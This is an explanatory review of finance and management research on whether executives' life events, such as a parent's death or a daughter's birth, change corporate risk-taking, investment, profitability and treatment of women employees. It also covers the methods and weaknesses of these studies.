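# Do Personal Life Events Change Executives' Appetite for Corporate Risk?

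## How researchers link an executive's private life to company risk

A life event is a dated change in an executive's private life, such as marrying, divorcing, having a child or losing a parent. Researchers in finance and management study whether these events change how much risk the company takes afterwards and how ethically it behaves. The field is small. Veter (2026), in *CEO influence on strategic decisions and firm outcomes*, observes that most work on executives' past experience has focused on their careers and largely ignored their private lives.

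This research faces two difficulties. Nobody can observe risk appetite, the amount of uncertainty a person will accept for a given expected gain. Companies also do not choose their executives at random. A board that wants to expand fast looks for someone bold, so a risky company can have a bold executive even if the executive's character did not influence its plans.

The idea that an executive's life matters to a company's decisions comes from upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategic choices and performance. Bekos and Chari (2026) recount in their review, *Upper Echelons Theory*, that many scholars at the time thought managers made little difference because organisations change slowly and markets constrain them. The theory holds that a strategic decision involves more information than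 anyone can absorb, so executives look at part of the situation, take in some of what they look at, and interpret it using what they already know and value. Hambrick (2007), in *Upper echelons theory*, wrote that executives' experiences, values and personalities affect how they interpret a situation and therefore what they choose.

Agency theory, the main rival to upper echelons theory, assumes that managers act in their own interest and that owners must steer them with pay and monitoring. On this view, a divorce matters to the company if it changes what the executive stands to gain or lose. Under upper echelons theory, it can matter even when the executive's pay and wealth stay the same.

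Supporters of the theory point out its limits. An executive's characteristics should affect company policy only where the executive has room to act, which scholars call managerial discretion. Critics also complain of a "black box" because studies use facts such as age or education as stand-ins for psychological processes that nobody has measured. A life event is another such stand-in, because public records can establish that an executive's father died but not how the death affected the executive.

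### Measuring risk and ethical conduct

In the standard economic model, expected utility theory, a person ranks gambles by the average of *u*(*w*), where *w* is wealth and *u* is the value the person puts on it. If *u* flattens as *w* grows, the person turns down an even bet for large stakes, and economists call that curvature risk aversion. Bromiley, Rau and Zhang (2017), in *Is R&D Risky?*, point out that risk preference in this model is only a description of the pattern of choices. Choices also depend on beliefs. An executive who cancels a new factory may have become more averse to risk, or may be just as willing to take risks but more pessimistic about demand. Managers also may not think in the model's terms. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded that managers do take risks and show preferences, but by a process somewhat different from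 weighing average outcomes against their spread.

So researchers infer an executive's appetite for risk from measures of the company's risk. Bromiley and colleagues sort the usual measures into four families, based on share prices, accounting returns, disagreement among stock analysts, and spending. For share prices, the researcher fits the line *R* = α + β*M* + ε, where *R* is the return on the company's shares in a period and *M* is the return on the whole market. The coefficient β measures how strongly the shares move with the market (systematic risk), and the spread of the leftover term ε measures how much the return varies for reasons specific to the company (unsystematic risk).

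Researchers have no agreed measure of ethical conduct either. *The private life of CEOs*, a review by Van Doorn, Heyden and Reimer (2023), cites studies of outcomes as different as employees' wages, corporate social responsibility (CSR) and the manipulation of reported earnings.

| Measure | What researchers typically compute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Spending on plant and equipment, divided by the previous year's total assets | A cut may reflect a shortage of good projects. |
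| Acquisitions | Number and dollar value of deals | Buying an unrelated business can steady a company's income, so more deals need not mean more risk. |
| Debt | Borrowing as a share of assets | Lenders also decide how much a company borrows. |
| Cash | Cash as a share of assets | A large reserve may be preparation for a takeover. |
| Share-price volatility | Spread of returns, often split into β and the remainder | Prices also move on news that has nothing to do with management. |
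| Earnings volatility | Spread of return on assets over several years | The years needed for the calculation blur the date of the event, and managers can smooth reported profit. |
| CSR rating | An agency's tally of strengths and weaknesses in community relations, employee relations, diversity, products and environment | In a single net score, a good diversity record can cancel out a poor environmental one. |
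| Pay | Women's earnings against men's, or employees' wages against the executive's own salary | The averages shift when people join or leave, even if nobody's pay changes. |
| Hiring | Women's share of staff or of new recruits | The share depends on who applied. |
| Injuries | Recorded workplace injuries per worker | Companies can under-report, and a fall may follow from doing less dangerous work. |
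| Accounting | Signs that managers moved profit between periods, or later corrections to the accounts | The estimate depends on a model of what undistorted accounts would have shown. |

Pay measures need particular care. *Daddy's Girl*, Ronchi and Smith's (2026) study of Danish managers, uses the ratio *w*F / (*w*F + *w*M), where *w*F and *w*M are women's and men's average earnings in a workplace. Equal pay gives 0.5. A workplace without women scores 0, so if it hires one woman at the men's average wage, the ratio jumps to 0.5 although nobody has had a raise. Ronchi and Smith chose the ratio because it keeps all-male workplaces in the data. They then separate how much of any change comes from a first woman arriving and how much comes from relative pay.

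Spending on research and development (R&D) may be a poor measure of corporate risk-taking, though many studies use it as one. Bromiley and colleagues compared it with eleven other indicators of company risk, using data from 2000 to 2012 on roughly 1,900 to 3,900 companies, and found no consistent positive relation. A single research project is risky, but when a company runs forty of them, the successes partly offset the failures. In a fast-moving industry such as mobile phones, a company that does no research may be taking the bigger risk.

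This stems from confusing a company's riskiness with the risks its managers choose to take, which DasGupta and Singh (2021), in *Antecedents of Firm's Risk-play*, say the empirical literature treats as interchangeable. Larraza-Kintana and colleagues (2007) add that a proxy based on one kind of action cannot separate intended from unintended risk, because the manager may not have seen the action as risky. All the measures in the table record corporate risk-taking, so researchers can only infer the executive's appetite for risk from them.

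### Four routes from event to company

Suppose a company cuts its investment after its chief executive's mother dies. The death could have led to the cut in several ways, and they have different implications for what the executive will do next.

One link is emotion. Bereavement can leave people anxious, and anxious people look for ways to reduce uncertainty. Liu, Sulaeman and colleagues (2023) base their study of bereaved managers, *Life is Too Short?*, on this idea. The executive's goals stay the same, but a gamble that seemed acceptable before the death feels worse afterward.

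An event may also change an executive's values, meaning what they think is worth pursuing. The usual example is a father who notices the unequal treatment of women once he has a daughter. Such a change should appear in hiring, pay or promotion, but there is no strong reason to expect the company's debt to change.

A third explanation is that life events change an executive's wealth and incentives, which can affect risk-taking even if feelings and values stay the same. An inheritance makes a bonus matter less. A divorce settlement can take a large part of an executive's shareholding, and a new child adds expenses and a reason to spend more time at home. The executive responds to these changes much as agency theory would predict.

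The last way personal events can affect company risk is by diverting an executive's attention to tasks such as arranging a funeral, settling an estate or dealing with custody lawyers. Reina and colleagues (2017), in *Adverse Effects of CEO Family-to-Work Conflict on Firm Performance*, argue that conflict between family and work wears down an executive's capacity for self-regulation, which makes their decisions less thorough. Distraction is easy to mistake for caution, since an executive with no time to examine acquisitions will probably sign fewer of them.

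The routes produce different patterns, and Liu and colleagues use several of these to design their tests. Distraction should fade once the practical duties end. An effect of inherited money should grow with the size of the estate, and an emotional effect should be larger when the death was unexpected. If bereaved executives are shifting effort from work to family, those with young children should shift most. Many events will involve more than one route, and divorce can plausibly involve all four, which makes it a poor event for telling them apart.

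### Three ways of comparing

Before asking how an event in an executive's life changed the company, a researcher has to show that it did. Liu and colleagues name two obstacles. The first is an omitted variable, a third factor that drives both the executive's characteristics and the company's policy. Age is an obvious candidate because older executives are more likely to have lost a parent and may also run older, steadier companies. The second is endogenous matching, which means that companies and executives choose each other. Bekos and Chari note that boards often appoint people because they seem suited to carry out a plan the board already has. Tracking a single company over time does not fully solve this, because boards tend to change the chief executive when they change the plan.

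In an ideal experiment, somebody would assign executives to companies by lottery. Researchers have three main substitutes.

The simplest method compares companies at one point in time. The researcher finds out, for example, which chief executives are married, computes a risk measure for each company, and checks whether the two are correlated after adjusting for company size, industry, the executive's age and anything else on record. This method needs no dated event, so samples can be large, and it can pick up influences too slow for any before-and-after comparison. But it can't account for variables that no database holds, or for how executives and companies are matched. If married executives run less risky companies, marriage may have made the executives more cautious, or less risky companies may hire the sort of person who marries.

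Difference-in-differences starts from a dated event, such as the death of a parent. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Find the companies whose executive experienced the event, and pair each with a similar company whose executive did not. Liu and colleagues match on industry, company size and the executive's age.
2. Measure the change at the affected companies from before the event to after it.
3. Measure the change at the paired companies over the same period.
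4. Subtract the second change from the first.

In a made-up example, capital spending falls from 6.0% of assets to 5.0% at the affected companies, and from 6.2% to 5.9% at the others. The estimated effect is (5.0 − 6.0) − (5.9 − 6.2), or −0.7 percentage points. The subtraction removes lasting differences between companies, including whatever led a board to pick its executive years ago, as well as the effects of recessions and other shocks that hit both groups equally.

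The comparison still depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event. Researchers can't verify this directly, but they can check whether the groups were already diverging in an earlier period, when the event should not yet have had any effect. The date of the event can also be misleading. Most deaths follow an illness the family knows about, so in their analysis of fund managers, Liu and colleagues start the event window two months before the death.

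The design is also less reliable when the company's situation may have helped cause the personal event. A parent's death is unlikely to depend on the company's investment plans. But a divorce may well follow a terrible year at work, and couples sometimes consider the job when deciding when to marry or have children.

The third design removes most of the choice by using a child's sex. Whether to have a child is a decision, but whether the child is a girl is close to chance. Ronchi and Smith compare managers who have the same number of children and who each have another while running the same workplace; some have a daughter and the rest a son. Their equation is, in simplified form,

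outcome = β × (number of daughters) + (effect of number of children) + (effect of this manager at this workplace) + (effect of the year) + error,

and β is the quantity of interest. The number of children has to stay fixed because people with more children tend to have more daughters. Without that term, β would pick up the effect of a large family. The term for each pairing of manager and workplace deals with endogenous matching, since it confines the comparison to changes under one manager in one place.

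Studies that lack children's birth dates compare executives by the mix of sons and daughters they already have. This requires the stronger assumption that parents do not decide whether to have another child based on the sexes of those they have. Researchers typically check this by testing whether people whose first child was a girl end up with more children than people whose first was a boy.

Parents' decisions about whether to have another child can distort birth statistics. A 2025 study of about 58,000 American nurses, summarised in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Biological sex at birth isn't random, study finds*, reported that mothers of three or more had all boys or all girls more often than chance would predict. Lok and Schnitzer (2025), in *Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss*, traced the excess to parents who want at least one boy and one girl. In the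 same data, 42.6% of families with two children of the same sex had a third, against 35.4% of families with a boy and a girl. Families with three or more children therefore include more that began with two boys or two girls than chance alone would produce. Simple chance predicts that the first three children share a sex in 25.1% of these families. Allowing for the parents' decisions raised the prediction to 27.4%, and the observed figure was 27.5%.

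Lok and Schnitzer make the stronger argument, and it also applies to executives. Fathers whose first two children were a boy and a girl had less reason to have a third, so those who did may have wanted a big family more than other fathers of three. Comparing executives by the mix of sons and daughters they have can pick up that difference. Starting the comparison at a birth avoids this problem, because the parents decided to have the child before chance determined its sex.

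Even so, researchers can't use this design to measure the effect of parenthood itself, because both groups of managers have had a child. In a family of fixed size, one more daughter also means one fewer son, and researchers can't tell from the comparison alone which made the difference. A separate before-and-after comparison of first births helps. A daughter might also affect how much leave a father takes or how soon he changes jobs, so Ronchi and Smith check both before they attribute anything to attitudes. Births are also scarce among managers and executives. Only about 4% of the manager–workplace pairings in Ronchi and Smith's Danish records include one, and the chief executives in Liu and colleagues' sample of large American companies were 54 on average.

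## The case that bereavement makes executives more cautious

Many chief executives lose a parent while in office, whereas few have a baby. A company's plans are also unlikely to cause a parent's death, so a change in risk-taking afterward is easier to attribute to the event than it is with most other life events. Liu and colleagues studied large American companies and, separately, mutual funds, and concluded that both chief executives and fund managers took less risk after a parent died.

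### Tracing the deaths

No public register links chief executives to their parents. Liu and colleagues began with 5,876 chief executives who ran companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, between 1994 and 2014. They left out banks and other financial companies. They looked up each executive by name, age and employment history in LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial database that draws on more than 37 billion US public records. The database lists people as relatives if they have the same surname and once lived at the same address, and the researchers assumed that relatives of the right age were the parents. They then searched for death records and found 317 parental deaths, which affected chief executives at 295 companies. They ran the same search for managers of actively managed share funds from 1999 to 2013 and found 161 deaths, which affected 304 funds.

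The method will miss some parents, such as a mother who remarried and changed her name, so a few executives in the comparison group may also have lost a parent. This would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

The researchers matched each company with a bereaved chief executive to one other company in the same broad industry and the same fifth of companies by size, choosing the one whose chief executive was closest in age. They did not match on how much the companies were already investing.

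### Investment and acquisitions

The table gives capital spending as a percentage of the previous year's assets. Each arrow runs from the year before the death to the year named in the first column.

| Year | Pairs of companies | Bereaved companies | Matched companies | Estimated effect (points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the death | 309 | 6.54 → 6.02 | 6.53 → 6.36 | −0.35 | −0.99 |
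| One year after | 234 | 6.69 → 5.78 | 6.19 → 6.32 | −1.05 | −2.14 |
| Two years after | 184 | 6.46 → 5.36 | 5.63 → 5.48 | −0.95 | −1.85 |
| Three years after | 144 | 6.75 → 5.18 | 5.37 → 5.25 | −1.45 | −2.45 |

For the year after the death, the difference-in-differences works out as

(5.78 − 6.69) − (6.32 − 6.19) = −0.91 − 0.13 = −1.04 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues report −1.05 because they used unrounded figures. Companies with bereaved executives cut spending while the matched companies slightly increased it, and the gap is about 16% of what the first group had been spending. For a company with $5 billion in assets, the gap is roughly $50 million a year.

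The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2. The estimate for the year after the death narrowly meets this threshold, but the estimate for the year of the death falls far short.

Acquisitions also fell. Companies with bereaved executives announced an average of 0.49 deals each in the year before the death and 0.32 in the year after, while the average for matched companies rose from 0.39 to 0.43. The estimated effect in that first year is −0.20, or one fewer deal for every five companies, with a t-statistic of −2.24. The estimate is −0.16 for the second year, which could be due to chance, and −0.26 for the third. The total value of the deals fell too.

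### Could the companies simply have been returning to normal?

The bottom row of the table has the largest estimate, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. By the third year, only 144 of the 309 pairs still had data. In those pairs, the companies with bereaved executives started 1.38 points above their matches and finished almost exactly level with them. Companies that have been investing unusually heavily tend to slow down eventually, even without a bereavement, so this convergence could account for nearly all of the 1.45-point effect.

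The two sides of the full group of 309 pairs started with almost equal investment rates, 6.54% and 6.53%. So in the pairs that dropped out, the companies with bereaved executives must on average have been investing less than their matches. Losing those pairs changed which companies Liu and colleagues were comparing, in a way that made a later fall in investment more likely.

They responded by testing for earlier trends. They moved the comparison back to two years before the death and found no sign that the two groups were already diverging. This is evidence against a one-off spike in spending just before the death, which would have appeared as a difference between those two years. It is weaker evidence against a longer boom, because a company that spent heavily for several years and then stopped would pass the test and still produce the pattern in the table.

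Convergence explains less of the result for the year after the death. Capital spending at the bereaved companies went from half a point above that of their matches to half a point below. A return to normal could account for the first half-point, but not for the further fall. When Liu and colleagues adjusted for factors including the previous year's profit, cash flow and sales growth, they estimated an effect of −0.89 points for that year. The fall in acquisitions is even harder to attribute to convergence. In the third-year group, the bereaved companies began with slightly more deals than their matches (0.45 against 0.38) and ended with far fewer (0.24 against 0.42). Bereaved chief executives probably did cut back, but the cut in capital spending was probably closer to half a point of assets than to one and a half.

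### Fund managers

A fund manager can change a portfolio within days, while a factory takes years to plan and build. Funds also publish daily returns, so the researchers could measure changes over months. Their main measure was tracking error, or how much a fund's daily returns stray from the average for funds with the same objective. At 239 bereaved managers' funds, it fell from 5.98% in the period three to six months before the death to 5.26% in the period two to twelve months after. At the matched funds, it barely moved, from 5.66% to 5.64%. The estimated effect is −0.69 percentage points, with a t-statistic of −2.88.

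Bereaved managers also changed their holdings. Liu and colleagues measured active share, the portion of a portfolio that differs from a benchmark. Their benchmark was the combined holdings of all funds with the same objective. Active share started at 81.5% for bereaved managers and 81.7% for the others, and within a year it was about 1.5 percentage points lower for the bereaved managers. Because the groups started almost level, the difference can't come from a starting gap closing, a problem that affects the later capital spending figures. Bereaved managers also moved a little over 1% of their portfolios from shares in smaller companies to shares in larger ones.

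The managers showed caution by copying their peers more, which reduced the risk of performing differently from other funds and having to explain why they trailed them. But their funds' β, the sensitivity to the market as a whole, did not fall and may have risen slightly, so investors would have lost at least as much in a crash as before.

Tracking error fell by about 0.8 points more at funds the bereaved manager ran alone than at funds run by a team. This is good evidence that the change came from the bereaved manager and not from something else at the fund. It is weaker evidence for any particular cause, because anxiety and time taken up by a funeral could each have a larger effect when there is no colleague to temper decisions or take over.

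### Profits fell before investment did

Greater caution came with lower profitability at first. In the year of the death, return on assets (net income divided by the previous year's assets) fell from 5.48% to 4.58% at companies with a bereaved executive and rose from 4.50% to 5.01% at the matched companies. The estimated effect is −1.41 percentage points (t = −1.96), and over a third of it comes from the improvement at the matched companies. Liu and colleagues found little difference in later years. Share returns were also lower in the year of the death, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

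Liu and colleagues connect the lower profit to the lower investment, but the timing fits poorly. Profit fell in the year of the death, when capital spending and acquisitions had hardly changed, and it had recovered by the time investment clearly fell. Some months of absence or unclear thinking by the executive would explain the bad year better than greater caution would.

Fund performance is consistent with this. Bereaved managers' funds underperformed the matched funds by about 3.45 percentage points over the fifteen months around the death, after adjusting for the types of share they held. These managers had earned almost nothing above the market return before the death, so copying others should have lost them little. A fall this large therefore suggests that they made worse decisions, not only safer ones. The finding is not secure, however. Liu and colleagues note that Chuprinin and Sosyura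 (2018) found no statistically significant effect when they ran one test on fund managers' parental deaths as part of a study of inheritance.

Boards seem to have made allowances for bereavement. At the matched companies, a year of below-median share returns raised the chance that the chief executive would leave the following year by about 12 percentage points, but it did not raise that chance at companies with bereaved executives. Bereavement had no clear effect on the overall rate of departures.

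### Anxiety as the explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute the caution to anxiety, which a parent's death can cause by reminding people that they too will die. In a 2019 draft that explains the psychology more fully, they cite experiments by Raghunathan and Pham in which anxious people preferred options with low risk and low reward, and laboratory experiments by Kuhnen and Knutson in which anxiety reduced risk-taking. They also cite Kettlewell's survey research on almost five thousand Australians, who became more averse to risk after a death in the family.

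But bereaved people are also sad, and sadness may make people take more risks. In the same experiments by Raghunathan and Pham, sad people preferred options with high risk and high reward, apparently to make up for a loss. Other researchers found no such effect. The emotional theory therefore predicts caution only if anxiety outweighs sadness, and Liu and colleagues measured neither in their executives. Without those measurements, a researcher could also have attributed an increase in acquisitions to sadness.

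Only the emotional account predicts that a sudden death should have a larger effect than an expected one. Liu and colleagues found obituaries for 192 of the 317 parents, but most did not give a cause of death. They could classify only 60 deaths, 16 as sudden or following a short illness and 44 as following a long illness. The effects were larger for the sudden deaths, as predicted.

The difference between sudden and expected deaths is too large to be credible as a general estimate. In the year after the death, the estimated fall in capital spending was 6 percentage points of assets greater for sudden deaths, but the average bereaved company in the study spends only about 6% of its assets. A few heavy investors among the 16 could produce such a number. Among fund managers, the researchers could identify only three sudden deaths.

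To keep the full sample, Liu and colleagues also treated a death as unexpected if the parent was among the youngest third to die, which for chief executives' parents meant 79 or under. All the estimates were again in the direction of greater caution, and half of those for chief executives were statistically significant. But few families would be completely surprised by a death at 78. Parents who die younger also tend to have younger children, and Liu and colleagues reported in their 2019 draft that most of the effects were stronger among younger managers. The comparison may therefore partly be between younger and older executives.

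### The rival explanations

Liu and colleagues argue against distraction as the explanation because the caution lasted for years, while practical duties such as settling an estate rarely do. For capital spending, that argument depends on the later rows of the table, where convergence is the bigger worry, although the fall in acquisitions also lasted. They also checked one duty that can take longer, selling the parent's house. Among 133 fund managers' parents with property records, only 24 deaths led to a sale, and nine of those sales came more than a year after the death.

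Liu and colleagues estimated each inheritance from typical house prices in the parent's neighbourhood. The median house was worth about $246,000, and for the median chief executive the house was worth 8.7% of a year's pay. The effects were no stronger where the house was worth more relative to pay. This method would miss large shareholdings left by a parent, but those are probably too rare to produce the average result.

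Executives with children under 18 did not cut back more than the others, and in a few tests they cut back less, even though they had the most reason to shift effort from work to home.

**Inactivity.** Grief might also sap a person's energy. Liu and colleagues counted chief executives' earnings calls, their interviews on the business channel CNBC and their companies' voluntary announcements. None of these fell after a death, and some rose. This rules out a collapse in public activity, but the counts do not measure how carefully an executive studied a possible acquisition, which is the sort of effort that matters here.

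Inheritance and family time look like unlikely explanations after these tests. Distraction is still a possible explanation for the first year, when profits fell, but a lasting change in attitude better fits the later fall in acquisitions. The same executive could experience both.

### Deaths in Danish executives' families

Researchers in Denmark don't have to guess family ties from surnames and addresses, because the civil registry records who is related to whom. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon matched this registry to the accounts of Danish limited companies and found 6,753 companies where the chief executive or a close relative had died between 1994 and 2002. The person who died was the chief executive in 1,035 cases, a parent in 3,348, a parent-in-law in 1,364, a spouse in 722 and a child in 284.

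Operating profit as a share of assets, after subtracting the industry average, fell by 1.66 percentage points after the death of a chief executive's child, 1.14 after that of a spouse and 0.60 after that of a parent. Similar deaths among board members and their families had no clear effect, which suggests that profit fell because the chief executive's own work suffered. The fall was about as large when the relative was 75 or older, so it was not caused by losing a relative who was a valuable employee.

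The deaths of parents and parents-in-law, however, had no dependable effect on profit. After Bennedsen and colleagues adjusted for company size, company age and industry profit, the estimated effect for both groups together was −0.19 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate turned slightly positive. Their sample was much larger than that of Liu and colleagues, who studied the same event.

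Part of the reason may be that the companies were very different. In their 2019 draft, Liu and colleagues reported that the Danish companies with bereaved executives had average assets of about $8 million, compared with $5.3 billion for the American companies in their own study. Bennedsen and colleagues also could not separate sudden deaths from expected ones. If an executive has spent a year looking after a dying parent, a comparison that starts at the death will understate the effect.

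The Danish researchers explain their results by distraction. They describe performance as *P* = *a* × *e*, where *a* is the executive's ability and *e* is effort. A death in the family leaves ability unchanged but reduces effort, so the change in performance is Δ*P* = *a* × Δ*e*. Losing a month of work therefore lowers performance more for an able executive than for a mediocre one. This explanation does not require the executive to have become more cautious. However, Bennedsen and colleagues did not measure hours worked, so they infer distraction from results, much as Liu and colleagues infer anxiety.

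They also report that growth in assets, their measure of investment, fell by 2.4 points. The fall is consistent with Liu and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about grief, because about half of the 2,041 deaths behind it were of chief executives themselves. A company that has just lost its chief executive may well put off expanding until it has found another. The other deaths were of spouses and children, and none were of parents.

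The two teams also disagree about which companies suffer most. After the 2,041 Danish deaths, profit fell mainly at companies that had been investing heavily. Liu and colleagues found the larger fall at companies that had been growing slowly. They argued that fast-growing companies may have been investing too much, so that cutting investment hurt them less.

The final Danish paper, by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) in the *Journal of Finance*, includes none of the family-death results and relies instead on chief executives' own hospital stays. Researchers drop analyses for many reasons, so the omission does not show that the results were wrong. But they remain working-paper results and offer little support for the claim that losing a parent makes an executive cautious.

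### Serious illness and a shorter career

Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) offer a third explanation in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*. They ran more than 70,000 automated searches of Google and the news archive Factiva for American chief executives who had fallen seriously ill, or whose spouse, child, parent or sibling had fallen seriously ill or died. They found 82 cases and kept the 60 in which the executive was in office before and after the event.

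Compared with similar companies, these 60 companies cut capital spending by 1.84 percentage points of assets and research spending by 0.75 points, and paid out 2.45 points more to shareholders. These changes resemble those after a parent's death, but here operating performance and share returns both improved.

Aktas and colleagues argue that such events shorten the time an executive expects to stay in the job. Someone who may leave in two years has less reason to begin a project that pays off in ten, and less reason to expand the company for their own benefit. They found that executives did leave sooner after these events. The cuts may have removed wasteful spending, which would explain why performance rose.

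This account is hard to apply to the death of a parent, since Liu and colleagues found no rise in departures after one. The sample also mixes an executive's own cancer with a brother's death, which could affect a person quite differently. Press searches are also biased, because they find only what executives or journalists chose to make public. The researchers dropped another 16 executives whose companies replaced them within a year, and this group probably included some of the worst affected.

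Even so, all three teams found that investment fell after a serious personal shock, despite using different events, countries and methods. INSEAD Knowledge also mentions studies in which chief executives chose lower-risk strategies or made fewer acquisitions after a fellow director died. But profit fell in two of the teams' studies and rose in the third. One team attributes its results to anxiety, another to distraction and the third to a shorter career. Only Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of bereavement on investment, so the evidence that bereavement makes executives more cautious depends heavily on the 317 deaths they studied.

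### Grief and earnings forecasts

Bereaved executives may also invest less because the future looks worse to them. Many companies publish earnings forecasts, which give some indication of what the chief executive expects. UNSW Business School's *How grief at work impacts CEOs (and their management forecasts)* describes research by Leye Li and co-authors on chief executives who had lost a former colleague. For up to a year afterwards, these executives issued more pessimistic forecasts, and they sounded more pessimistic on calls with investors. The closer they had been to the person who died, the stronger the effect.

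Chief executives reacted less if they were older, had been through a similar loss before, or had many professional contacts. Li suggests that experience helps people cope with the shock. This matches the stronger effects among younger managers in Liu and colleagues' 2019 draft. Because the effect varies, an average will overstate it for some executives and understate it for others.

Losing a colleague may affect an executive differently from losing a parent, and more than 95% of the deaths in this research affected male chief executives. A low forecast is also an imperfect guide to what an executive believes, because he or she may publish one to beat it later. But if a parent's death causes the same pessimism, some of the investment cuts may reflect that pessimism rather than a loss of appetite for risk.

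The pessimism had faded after about a year, but bereaved executives in Liu and colleagues' sample were still making fewer acquisitions in the third year. Pessimism could therefore explain much of the first year's cuts, but probably not the later ones. This comparison is rough, and a firmer answer would need both forecasts and investment figures for the same bereaved executives.

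## The case that daughters change executives' ethical choices

Researchers who study executives' daughters look for a change in values, especially in how men in authority treat women, rather than the change in caution that researchers look for in bereaved executives. They use the term "daughter effect" for the claim that having a daughter rather than a son changes a parent's attitudes or decisions. In 1991 the sociologist R. L. Warner reported that American and Canadian parents of daughters were more likely to support feminist positions. Economists and political scientists later looked for the same effect in people with power.

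### Legislators, judges and chief executives

Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, compared members of the US Congress who had the same number of children. Each additional daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. Congress suits this kind of study because votes are public and researchers can usually learn about members' families.

Glynn and Sen, in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, found a similar pattern among 224 judges on the US federal courts of appeals. They collected 990 cases from 1996 to 2002, mostly about sex discrimination at work, and counted a vote as feminist if it at least partly favoured the woman's side. Among judges with the same number of children, those with at least one daughter cast feminist votes about 7 percentage points more often. Further daughters made no clear difference. Appeals judges can't ask for particular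 cases, so judges with daughters could not have picked the ones they cared about.

Cronqvist and Yu (2017), in *Shaped by their daughters*, tested this idea on chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies, between 1992 and 2012. No database lists executives' children, so they used public sources to identify 1,084 children of 416 chief executives. They measured the companies' conduct with corporate social responsibility ratings from the research firm KLD. After adjusting for industry, company, the executive's characteristics and the number of children, they found that the rating was about 9.1% higher, relative to the median company, when the chief executive had a daughter. The difference associated with having a female chief executive was about four times as large.

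Cronqvist and Yu also estimate that a typical company whose chief executive has a daughter spends an extra 10.4% of its net income each year on social responsibility. A tenth of a large company's profit is a lot to attribute to the sex of an executive's children, which is a reason to suspect that the effect, or its conversion into money, is overestimated.

An earlier version of the paper had larger numbers. Money, a personal finance magazine, reported ratings 11.9% higher and extra spending of 13.9% of net income, based on 379 companies. CEIBS, the business school where Yu teaches, put the spending at $59.5 million a year in *CEOs with daughters make kinder, gentler bosses?* Estimates often change between drafts, but one that shrinks by almost a quarter is not very precise.

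### Family size and first-born children

All three teams hold the number of children fixed, and for Cronqvist and Yu this matters a great deal, because their main comparison is between executives with and without a daughter. If boys and girls are equally likely, the chance of having at least one daughter among *n* children is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

which is 50% for one child, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. The executives in their sample had 2.6 children on average. Without the adjustment, the comparison would largely be between big families and small ones.

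Parents' decisions about whether to have another child can still distort the result. Suppose that after two boys, conservative couples stop having children while liberal couples try again for a girl. The two-child families without a daughter are then mostly conservative, so parents of daughters look more liberal even though having a daughter hasn't changed anyone's views.

Among judges with two children, 32% of Republican appointees had two boys, compared with 15% of Democratic appointees. Chance alone would give about 25%. Only 77 judges had two children, so luck could have produced the gap.

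Comparing parents by the sex of their first child avoids the problem, because every parent stays in the comparison whether or not they have more children. Glynn and Sen had no data on birth order, so they looked instead at the 21 judges with an only child and found a difference of 16 percentage points between those with a daughter and those with a son. This test is weaker because these couples stopped at one child after they knew its sex. Cronqvist and Yu did know the birth order, and they report that their result held for first-born daughters.

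Cronqvist and Yu ran a second check on companies that changed chief executive, and the estimate was about the same size. The result could still come from how boards choose executives, if boards that want a better social record pick men with a particular outlook and those men happen to have more daughters. Cronqvist and Yu tried to address one version of this problem by matching executives on their political preferences, and the effect remained. They could not observe the same executive before and after he had a daughter.

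### Danish managers before and after a birth

Ronchi and Smith used Danish registers that record when each father had a child and where he was working at the time. Their sample covers 1992 to 2017 and contains 6,701 pairings of a male manager with a workplace he was managing when he had a child. They included only workplaces with a single manager, who probably does the hiring. These workplaces have 12 or 13 employees on average but together account for about a third of Danish employment.

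The table shows how much a workplace changed after its manager's first daughter was born, compared with workplaces whose managers had a son but still had no daughter.

| Outcome | Average | Change after a first daughter (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average pay as a share of women's plus men's | 39% | +1.72 | 0.59 |
| Women's share of staff | 34% | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| Women's share of new recruits | 34% | +1.53 | 0.75 |
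| Chance that the best-paid employee is a woman | 27% | +2.16 | 1.01 |
| New recruits as a share of all staff | 32% | +0.82 | 0.58 |
| Full-time employees as a share of all staff | 71% | −0.01 | 0.51 |

Dividing the first two changes by their averages gives the paper's headline figures, increases of 4.4% in women's relative earnings and 2.9% in their employment. The employment increase is one percentage point, which in workplaces of 12 or 13 people means one more woman for every eight workplaces. The estimate for relative earnings is almost three times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence. The employment estimate only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

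The 4.4% change came mostly from hiring rather than raises. About 30% of it comes from all-male workplaces hiring a first woman. The rest comes from workplaces that already had women, largely because the managers hired more women into well-paid, full-time jobs. Pay for women who already worked for these managers changed by about 1.6%, with a standard error just as large, so they may have received no raise at all. Ronchi and Smith found raises of roughly 3% to 4% for women under 40 who worked full-time, had more education or held more skilled jobs, and none for comparable men. These raises may reflect promotions, but they appear only in subgroups and so deserve less weight than the hiring figures.

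These managers did not hire more people overall, and their average labour cost per employee did not change. They seem to have hired women where they would otherwise have hired similar men. They also did not hire more part-timers or more mothers of small children, as they might have if fatherhood had simply made them keener on family-friendly work. The female share of staff is about 5 percentage points higher in workplaces run by women than in similar ones run by men, and having a first daughter closes roughly a fifth of that gap.

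For second and later daughters, the estimated change in relative earnings was 0.50 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.63). Ronchi and Smith infer that the first daughter matters most. They may be right, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The estimates for first and later daughters differ by 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the two are treated as independent.

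The timing is more informative. Workplaces whose managers later had a daughter followed the same trend before the birth as those whose managers later had a son. A gap opened straight after the birth and was still there eight years later. Hiring can produce a gap this quickly because a small Danish workplace of twelve replaces about four people a year.

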